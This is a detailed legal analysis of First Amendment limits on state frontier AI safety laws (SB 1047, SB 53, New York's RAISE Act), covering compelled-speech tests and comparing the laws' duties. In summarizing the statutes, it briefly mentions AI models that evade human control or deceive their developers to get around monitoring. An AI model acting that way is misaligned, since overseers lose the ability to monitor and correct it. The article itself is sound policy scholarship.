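# Safety Mandates, Transparency Duties and the First Amendment in State Frontier AI Laws

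## How does free speech law treat rules on conduct and duties to disclose?

State frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most powerful AI models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would mostly have governed what those companies do. California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026, mostly govern what they publish and report. Courts treat these as different kinds of law under the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which bars federal and state governments from abridging freedom of speech. If a state orders a company not to release a dangerous product, it imposes a conduct duty, and a court may review the order as ordinary business regulation, which courts usually uphold. An order to publish a safety plan is a disclosure duty. It may have to pass a stricter test because it regulates speech, even though publishing a plan looks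 like the lighter burden.

### Companies and compelled speech

Companies have free speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court treated social-media companies as speakers when they choose and rank the posts in a feed. A profit motive does not remove this protection. The Court observed in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011) that a great deal of vital expression has an economic motive.

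According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the U.S. Congress, the Supreme Court did not squarely hold that the First Amendment protects purely commercial speech, such as advertising, until 1976. The Court based that protection mainly on the value of the information to consumers, and it left governments free to ban false or misleading advertising. Commercial speech has had less protection than other speech ever since, but its boundary is uncertain. The Court has defined it both as speech that does no more than propose a transaction and, more broadly, as expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and the audience. A price list fits both definitions, but a company's public report on the dangers of its own product fits neither very well. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has declined to treat some reports of that kind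 as commercial speech.

Forcing someone to speak counts as regulating speech because the right to speak includes a right to keep quiet. In 1943 the Supreme Court struck down a West Virginia rule that made schoolchildren salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. In 1977 it did the same to a New Hampshire law that made motorists display "Live Free or Die" on their license plates. Those cases concerned belief, but the principle also covers plain facts. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (2006), known as *FAIR*, the Court accepted that even a notice of when and where an army recruiter will meet students raises a First Amendment question if the government compels it. A law that requires a particular message also changes the content of what the speaker would otherwise have said, so courts class it as content-based and presume it unconstitutional unless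 an exception applies.

### Rules aimed at conduct

Almost all business rules affect speech in some way. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring, for example, forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, but it is still a rule about conduct. Lawyers call this kind of side effect on speech an "incidental burden." If the conduct being regulated has no significant expressive element, a court generally asks only whether the rule is a rational way to deal with the problem.

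The leading case on conduct that carries a message is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The government had reasons for wanting draft cards intact that were unrelated to his opinions. Under the *O'Brien* test, a rule that burdens expressive conduct stands if it furthers a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burdens speech no more than is essential to that interest. As the Court explained in *FAIR*, a rule meets the last condition if the government would achieve its aim less effectively without it, even if a challenger can propose a less restrictive alternative.

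The law schools in *FAIR* had restricted military recruiters because they objected to the armed forces' policy on gay service members. Congress responded with the Solomon Amendment, which withheld certain federal funds from a university unless it gave the military the same access to students as other employers. The schools argued that this compelled them to speak, since they would have to send emails and post notices for the army. All eight justices who took part rejected the argument. They reasoned that the statute regulated conduct and that any speech it required was incidental. Congress had not dictated what the emails said, and a school had to send them for the army only if it sent them for other recruiters. The schools also could not turn their conduct into speech by explaining what they meant by it. If they could, anyone who announced that he was refusing to pay income tax as a protest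 could subject the tax code to First Amendment review.

*Sorrell* limits states' ability to defend a law as a regulation of commerce or conduct. Unless the doctor consented, Vermont barred pharmacies from supplying records of individual doctors' prescriptions for marketing and barred drug makers from using them to market their products. Researchers, insurers and journalists could still use the records. The state argued that the law was only a commercial regulation and that selling data is conduct. In a similar case, a federal appeals court had given such data no more protection than beef jerky. The Supreme Court saw a strong argument that the records were speech, since creating and sharing information generally is, but did not decide the question. Vermont had singled out marketing and drug company sales staff after finding that their messages often conflicted with the state's goals. Because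 the law's burden depended on the message and the speaker, the Court found it more than incidental.

A disclosure duty is hard to classify as a conduct rule because, if the statute orders publication itself, there may be no other conduct for the publication to be incidental to. The exception is disclosure that is part of an activity the state already regulates. In Planned Parenthood v. Casey (1992), since overruled on abortion itself, the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania require doctors to describe the risks of an abortion before performing one, because the conversation was part of practicing medicine. The Congressional Research Service concludes that a disclosure rule probably gets this treatment only as part of a larger scheme that regulates commercial conduct. It reported that the Court had never explicitly upheld a commercial disclosure requirement on that ground.

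Federal courts increasingly cite *FAIR* when they reject challenges to compelled commercial speech, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-side legal group critical of the trend. One of its examples is a mandate that drug companies attest that a government-set price is "fair." That attestation is very different from the emails about room bookings at issue in *FAIR*. Vermont's defeat in *Sorrell* is a reason to doubt that the Supreme Court would go that far.

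### The three tests for speech rules

Once a court decides that a law regulates speech directly, much depends on which of three tests it picks.

Strict scrutiny is the default for content-based laws, including most laws that compel speech. The state must prove that its law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The law usually fails if there is a less restrictive alternative, meaning another way to reach the same aim that would burden speech less. Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015) contains a standard modern statement of the test. In that case, an Arizona town had set tighter limits on signs directing people to church services than on political signs, and it lost. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny.

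The Central Hudson test is intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech. In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric utilities to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The utility that challenged the order gave its name to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). The ban was still in place three years after the shortage had passed, as the educational site Teaching American History recounts, and the Court struck it down by eight votes to one. A court applying the test first asks whether the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading; if it fails on either count, the state may prohibit it. Otherwise the state must show three things:

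- its interest is substantial;
- the regulation directly advances that interest;
- the regulation is no more extensive than necessary.

Saving energy was a substantial interest and New York's ban served it, but the ban failed the last part of the Central Hudson test because it also covered advertising for equipment that would have reduced energy use. Other laws have passed the test, though commentators cited by the Congressional Research Service find that the Supreme Court has increasingly struck down restrictions on commercial speech.

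The Zauderer test is the lenient one, and it applies only to required disclosures. In 1982, Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients who had been injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that they would owe no legal fees if they recovered nothing. He received a public reprimand, partly because the advertisement didn't mention that a losing client might still owe court costs, which are separate from fees. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the parts of the reprimand that punished him for using a drawing of the device and for offering legal advice, but upheld the part about court costs.

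The Court reasoned that commercial speech is protected because it informs consumers, so an advertiser's interest in withholding a fact about his own services is "minimal." A state may therefore require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and is not "unjustified or unduly burdensome." Ohio did not have to survey the public to prove that people confuse fees with costs, or choose the least restrictive means. The Court noted that in its earlier cases, disclosure had been the less restrictive alternative to a ban. When courts apply this test, most disclosure laws survive.

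Justice William Brennan thought his colleagues had overstated the difference between forcing speech and suppressing it. In his partial dissent, he accepted that the analysis should differ somewhat, but he would still have required states to show that a disclosure rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. This standard is close to the Central Hudson test, and the disagreement over how strictly to review disclosure rules continues.

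### How *NIFLA* narrowed the lenient test

For years lower courts read *Zauderer* broadly, using it to uphold calorie counts in restaurants, labels on products that contain mercury, and country-of-origin labels on meat. But in 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered a rule that made companies disclose whether their products used "conflict minerals" from the Congo region. It refused to treat the disclosure as factual and uncontroversial because the label carried a moral accusation. Courts still usually gave lenient review to rules requiring true and relevant statements about a product.

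The Supreme Court unsettled the law on duties to disclose in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*. California had required two notices from crisis pregnancy centers, which try to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost family planning services, including abortion, and give a phone number. Unlicensed centers had to state, on site and in all their advertising, that they had no medical license. The Court held, five to four, that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

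The majority held that the Zauderer test did not apply to the notice for licensed clinics because the notice described the state's services, not the clinics' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." The notice would also have failed intermediate scrutiny because most of California's nearly 1,000 community clinics did not have to post it and the state could have run its own publicity campaign.

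The ruling on unlicensed centers may matter more for ordinary businesses, because there the majority assumed that the Zauderer test applied and still struck the notice down. Even under that lenient test, California had to prove that the notice addressed a harm that was "potentially real not purely hypothetical" and that it was no broader than reasonably necessary. The state had shown no evidence that women were mistaking the centers for licensed clinics. The notice was also a heavy burden, because the state dictated its text and required it in as many as 13 languages in some counties.

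*NIFLA* also treated "uncontroversial" as a requirement separate from truth. *The Demise of Zauderer* (2019), a law review article, contrasts the ruling with those of other courts that had asked only whether the required information was true. After *NIFLA*, a company can concede that a statement is true and still object that its subject is contested. The Court did not explain how contested the subject must be, or by whom. It said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, still warned that the majority's approach could bring radical change, according to the Free Speech Center.

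The other open dispute is whether the Zauderer test covers disclosure rules that serve purposes other than preventing deception. Those who would limit it to preventing deception point to the wording of the 1985 holding and note that the Supreme Court has applied the test only to misleading advertising. In 2010 the Court applied it again, to lawyers who promised debt relief without mentioning bankruptcy. In 2001 it refused to apply the test to a mandatory levy that funded mushroom advertising, partly because nobody claimed that the levy was needed to keep the growers' own advertising honest.

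Several appeals courts take the broader view and accept other purposes, such as public health. Their reasoning is stronger, because if a seller has little interest in withholding a fact about his product, that interest is no greater when the state aims to protect health than when it aims to prevent fraud. But *NIFLA* expressly left open what kind of state interest is enough. Sokhansanj and Arnold call the narrow view a minority position, though it already has some influence. In March 2026 a federal judge in California reviewed a state law that requires AI developers to post summaries of their training data. He suggested that the summaries might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the Central Hudson test instead of the Zauderer test because he thought the case was too far from misleading advertising.

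### One notice under three tests

If a city required phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow, the requirement would very likely fail strict scrutiny. Even if the city's interest in health is compelling, it could put up its own posters, and a court would probably strike down the rule because of that less restrictive alternative.

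The outcome under the Central Hudson test would depend on evidence, and a city with good studies might win. Health is a substantial interest, but the city would have to show that a notice in a shop actually helps to protect it, and that the wording and the range of shops covered go no further than necessary.

Under the Zauderer test, the city should be able to defend the notice with a weaker justification, because the notice is short, concerns the product on sale, and states what a federal guideline provides. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that the Ninth Circuit upheld an ordinance of this kind in 2019. The judges acknowledged disagreement about the dangers of phone radiation but found that the city was not forcing retailers to take sides in a heated political controversy. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and about the weedkiller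 glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. A phone notice might be less likely to survive in those courts.

If the city replaced the notice with a ban on selling phones that exceed a radiation limit, the rule would burden shops far more. But leaving aside whether federal law lets a city impose such a ban, a court would probably see no speech to protect and ask only whether the ban was rational.

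### Early rulings and challenges to whole laws

Companies that object to a new law often ask at once for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends enforcement while the case goes on. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A final ruling comes later, on a fuller record, and may go the other way. *NIFLA* was decided at this preliminary stage, and the Court left California free to gather better evidence to justify its required notice to clients of unlicensed centers. In xAI's challenge to the training-data law, which is at the same stage, the judge refused to suspend the law but cautioned that the company could still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing" as the case develops.

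A company can challenge a law as applied or on its face. In an as-applied challenge, it argues that the law is unconstitutional in its own case, and a win may leave the law in force for everyone else. In a facial challenge, it asks the court to strike down the whole law. Outside free speech cases, a facial challenger generally has to show that the law has no valid applications, or at least no plainly legitimate sweep. The First Amendment standard is easier to meet but still demanding. The challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial in number compared with its legitimate ones.

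*Moody* shows how much work a facial challenge can require. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, had brought facial challenges to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts and required them to explain removals to users. One appeals court had blocked the Florida law, and another had let the Texas law stand. The Supreme Court vacated both decisions because the lower courts had focused mainly on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. They had not asked whether the laws also covered direct messages, email filters or customer reviews on a shopping site, where the answer might differ. For the duty to explain removals, the lower courts would have to decide whether the required disclosures unduly burdened expression on each covered service. Only then could they weigh the law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional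 ones.

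## What did SB 1047 require, and what did the later laws keep?

A court that hears a challenge to one of these laws has to examine each duty separately, so the usual description of SB 1047 as regulating conduct and the later laws as regulating disclosure is too rough. SB 1047 also required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so the later laws mainly removed duties. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the largest developers must follow the safety plans they publish, so these laws also regulate conduct.

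California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which had the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed its replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### What SB 1047 would have required

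The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to anyone who trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered companies that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning (further training) such a model. Coverage did not depend on a company's revenue.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm," which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

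SB 1047's conduct duties started before training. The bill required a developer to have cybersecurity protections against theft and misuse, and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release or use the model. The bill also required companies that rent out computing power to identify customers who used enough of it to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work.

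SB 1047 also imposed disclosure duties. Before training, a developer would have had to write a "safety and security protocol," publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general. The protocol had to describe in detail how the company would test for danger and when it would order a full shutdown. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

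A senior executive also had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general, the first due within 30 days of release. The statement had to assess how serious the model's potential harms were and how likely the company's own protocol was to fail to prevent them. A company that objected to giving the government its opinion of its own product's dangers could therefore have raised a compelled speech claim against SB 1047 as well. Companies also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

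### The four texts side by side

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses different terms. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The bill replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades human control.

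New York adopted these definitions in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act. The earlier version that both houses passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was much closer to SB 1047.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
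|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost; large-scale fine-tuners; computing cluster operators | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Same as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
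| Shutdown capability | Required | None | None | None |
| Testing | Risk assessment before release; repeatable test records | Framework must describe how the developer assesses risk | Protocol must describe testing; repeatable test records | Same as SB 53 |
| Safeguards | Reasonable care to install appropriate ones | Those in the developer's own framework | Appropriate safeguards before deployment | Those in the developer's own framework |
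| Ban on release | Yes, if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Yes, if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None based on risk; large developers must file a disclosure statement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year, with a published report | None | None | None |
| Published plan | Redacted safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Redacted safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework, "in detail" |
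| Release-time report | Compliance statement to the attorney general within 30 days | Public transparency report by the time of release | None | Same as SB 53 |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower rules | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and officers | Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | None | None |
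| False-statement ban | Statements about the protocol that violate other state law | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | Knowingly false or misleading statements or omissions in or about required documents | Same as SB 53 |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
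| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for the disclosure statement |

### What SB 53 removed, narrowed and added

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown capability and audits, its release ban, and its duties for computing companies, but kept most of the disclosure duties. A "frontier AI framework" replaces the safety and security protocol, and only large frontier developers have to publish one. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally.

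SB 53 also added disclosure duties. When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. SB 1047 would have required developers to send a similar assessment to the attorney general rather than publish it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

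SB 53 kept SB 1047's incident reporting requirement but narrowed it. SB 1047 covered several kinds of event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Under SB 53, unauthorized access to the weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's most dangerous model and nobody had yet been harmed, SB 1047 would probably have required a report within three days, while SB 53 would require none. Most of the other incidents on SB 53's list also involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

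SB 53's whistleblower protections are also narrower. SB 1047 protected employees in general, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though other staff keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

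The maximum penalty for the worst violations is much lower under SB 53 than it would have been under SB 1047. For a model whose computing power cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. But SB 1047 reserved its large penalties for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer only failed to publish its protocol, the attorney general could have sought a court order or other relief, but the bill set no fine. SB 53 does set a fine for large developers that withhold a required document, so they face a more direct financial risk than they would have under SB 1047. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

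### The conduct duty that remains

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The law therefore regulates conduct as well as disclosure, because a developer must implement and follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The amended RAISE Act contains the same requirement and a similar penalty clause.

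Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has added certain safeguards. If the company releases such a model without them, it violates both states' laws, even if it has published every required document and told the truth in all of them. For that company, the framework works much like SB 1047's ban on release.

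The main difference is who sets the standard. SB 1047 also required developers to implement their protocols as written, but a protocol had to contain protections that would satisfy a legal duty of reasonable care. The release ban would have applied whatever the protocol contained. Under SB 53, the company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. The statute defines a framework as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so a company can't publish an empty document, but the statute doesn't require the safeguards to be adequate.

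A company may also weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore holds a company to its current promises, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep them modest. One of the harder questions about both laws is whether this kind of duty regulates conduct or speech, because the company writes the commitments itself, but the state requires it to publish them and then enforces them.

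### What a developer may redact

All four texts let developers redact the documents they publish. This matters in a free speech challenge because a disclosure requirement that threatens trade secrets is easier to attack as unduly burdensome. SB 1047 allowed redactions only if they were reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, or information that state or federal law makes confidential. The same grounds applied to the auditor's report.

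The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 had a longer list of grounds for redaction. A developer could redact to protect trade secrets, the privacy of employees or customers, or public safety to the extent that it could reasonably predict the danger. It could also withhold confidential or otherwise controlled information if state or federal law required it.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both let a developer redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Both require the developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

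SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general demand the unredacted protocol. New York's June text gave officials a similar right, subject only to redactions required by federal law. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no equivalent clause, so a developer can withhold passages from the government as well as the public unless officials obtain them by some other legal route. Reports about incidents and internal use do go to the state, but both laws exempt them from public records requests.

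### New York before and after

New York legislators had cut provisions from their bill before Hochul asked for changes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March, required annual third-party audits and protected employees who disclosed serious risks. Neither provision was in the text that passed in June. Some accounts of the signed act missed this change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), for example, lists an annual independent audit that appears only in the March draft.

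The June text still had two strong conduct rules. A large developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a frontier model, and it could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploying" included the company's own use of the model. Hochul signed this text on December 19, 2025, after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it in the new year. The follow-up bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment, repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one.

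The amendment deleted:

- the duty to install appropriate safeguards;
- the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk;
- the duty to keep test records that would let outsiders repeat the tests;
- officials' right to see the safety plan without most of its redactions;
- the clause that let the attorney general seek a court order against a violation.

Other provisions became weaker. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The definition of an incident narrowed in the same way as California's. Coverage now depends on a company's annual revenue instead of its spending on computing, at least for the framework and the other heavier duties. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers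 still got some wins* (2025) points out that many AI companies raise a lot of venture capital but earn little, and that developers in China generally have lower revenue. Such companies could train very powerful models while staying below the $500 million revenue threshold.

According to City & State, Hochul opened negotiations by offering a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. The final law is still close to it, and even the legislative findings follow California's, listing wildfire forecasting among the benefits AI could bring to New York. But the sponsors won several changes. Developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and that period can start when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, whereas in California it need only describe how the company "approaches" it.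 This wording probably requires companies to make more specific promises in their New York frameworks, which they must then keep.

The false-statement ban became broader in one respect. The June text covered only knowing falsehoods and omissions in or about the documents that the act required. The amended text covers any materially false or misleading statement about a model's catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, so it could apply to a blog post or an executive's remarks in an interview. A developer has a defense if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

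New York also added a filing requirement that neither California bill contained. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contact people. It must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Although the requirement takes the form of a ban on releasing models, a company can meet it by filing and paying, however dangerous its model may be.

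A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the filings and incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. The rulemaking authority is broad, since the office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, including a duty to send it frontier AI frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53. The department's enforcement role is more limited. It can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement and collect unpaid assessments, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalties of $1 million and $3 million.

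The final New York text has no whistleblower provision. Members of the public, who presumably include a developer's employees, may report a critical safety incident to the new office, but the act does not prohibit retaliation against them. An employee who reports an incident would have to rely on other employment law, which the act leaves in place.

### Why the design changed

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to what the bill would regulate. He argued that a test based on cost and computing power could miss smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous, giving the public a "false sense of security." He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

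In his veto message, he accepted that developers must adopt safety protocols and called for proactive guardrails and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors, so he did not object to conduct rules in principle. SB 53 does little to meet his main objection, since it keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and exempts companies with lower revenue from its heavier duties. The veto is therefore a better explanation for SB 1047's failure than for SB 53's reliance on disclosure.

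The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a working group published at Newsom's request in June 2025, probably had more to do with that. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature cited the report and credited the group with "sound principles." The legislature argued that better public information would increase trust and accountability, and that incident reports would help the state spot emerging dangers. It also noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. Making an existing practice mandatory burdens those companies much less than requiring a shutdown capability or banning a release. The legislature acknowledged that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care." This approach does not require such care, whereas SB 1047 would have made reasonable care a legal duty.

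Industry pressure also played a part, although it is hard to say how much. Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). City & State reports that powerful AI developers also obtained significant changes to SB 53 before it passed. But a legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists that bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, all advocacy groups, so some supporters of regulation evidently thought a disclosure law was worth having.

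The governor's role is clearer in New York. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025), Hochul wrote that the June bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The criticism has some force, since the bill did not define an "unreasonable risk" or "appropriate" safeguards. But she called the agreed changes "clarifications," even though they deleted a ban on dangerous releases. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to replace the entire text with California's law or veto the bill.

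Hochul also wanted the two states to have the same rules. CIO Dive quotes her saying that New York's law would create a "unified benchmark" with California's while the federal government lagged behind. Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies, welcomed the alignment in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy." Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from technology companies and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), called the act a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms."

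None of these public explanations shows that anyone weighed the risk of a free speech challenge. Newsom's veto message never mentions the First Amendment. It praises California's "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom," but only as a reason for the state's lead in AI. The findings in SB 53 and in New York's amendment discuss transparency and public safety, and Hochul's stated concerns were specificity and consistency with California. Legislators and their lawyers may have considered the question in committee or in private, but their public reasons offer little evidence that they chose disclosure because it was constitutionally safer.

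In December 2025, after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the federal government might attack the RAISE Act's disclosure and framework requirements as compelled speech. The amendment that Hochul signed three months later kept those requirements and added to them.

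## How exposed were SB 1047's safety mandates to a free speech challenge?

SB 1047 never took effect, so no court reviewed it. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm would probably have been its most vulnerable provision. Some developers release a model by posting its weights online for anyone to download, and a company could argue that this is publishing. Courts are especially hostile to a "prior restraint," a rule or order that stops speech before it happens. The duties to secure a model and to be able to shut it down would have been the least vulnerable, because a company could obey them without changing anything it said.

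| Duty | Speech it could burden | Test a court would probably apply | Strength of the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability and cybersecurity | Almost none | Whether the rule is rational | Very weak |
| Testing before release | Publication, if tests delay it | Whether the rule is rational, or *O'Brien* | Weak |
| Safeguards | The model's answers to users | *O'Brien*, or strict scrutiny if the answers count as protected speech | Moderate |
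| Release ban | Publication of weights; users' access to the model | *O'Brien*, with a real chance of strict scrutiny | The strongest, though still more likely to fail than succeed |
| Civil penalties | None beyond the duty they enforce | The test for that duty | The same as for that duty |

### Shutdown, security and testing

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, a capability they could have built without publishing, withholding or altering a word. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the duty applied only to models that developers controlled, so a downloaded model would not have contained a kill switch. The bill required only the ability to shut down, and left each developer to describe in its own protocol when it would do so. That weakens the objection a challenger could raise that switching off a popular chatbot would silence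 the people who write with it.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a case about encryption software, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a city could abuse its building permits to punish a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but that this danger is too remote to make the permit system a prior restraint. The danger to speech from SB 1047's shutdown rule is similarly remote. The bill's duty to protect a model against theft is even less exposed to a free speech challenge, since a company that keeps its weights secret does not want to publish them.

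The testing requirement comes closer to regulating speech. A newspaper could object if a state made it study the likely effects of an article before printing it. But if a court regarded an AI model as a product, the requirement would look more like a crash test for a new car. The bill did not require developers to get official approval of the results, observe a waiting period, or publish their test records.

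### The argument that releasing a model is publishing

A challenge to the release ban would have started from cases holding that computer code can be speech. In the 1990s the federal government restricted exports of encryption software and counted posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student, therefore needed a license to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. It found the licensing system an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had boundless discretion, faced no firm deadline once they referred an application to the President, and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

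The Sixth Circuit ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, agreed in *Universal v. Corley* (2001) that code can be speech. That case concerned DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges compared code to a musical score, which the First Amendment protects even though most people cannot read it.

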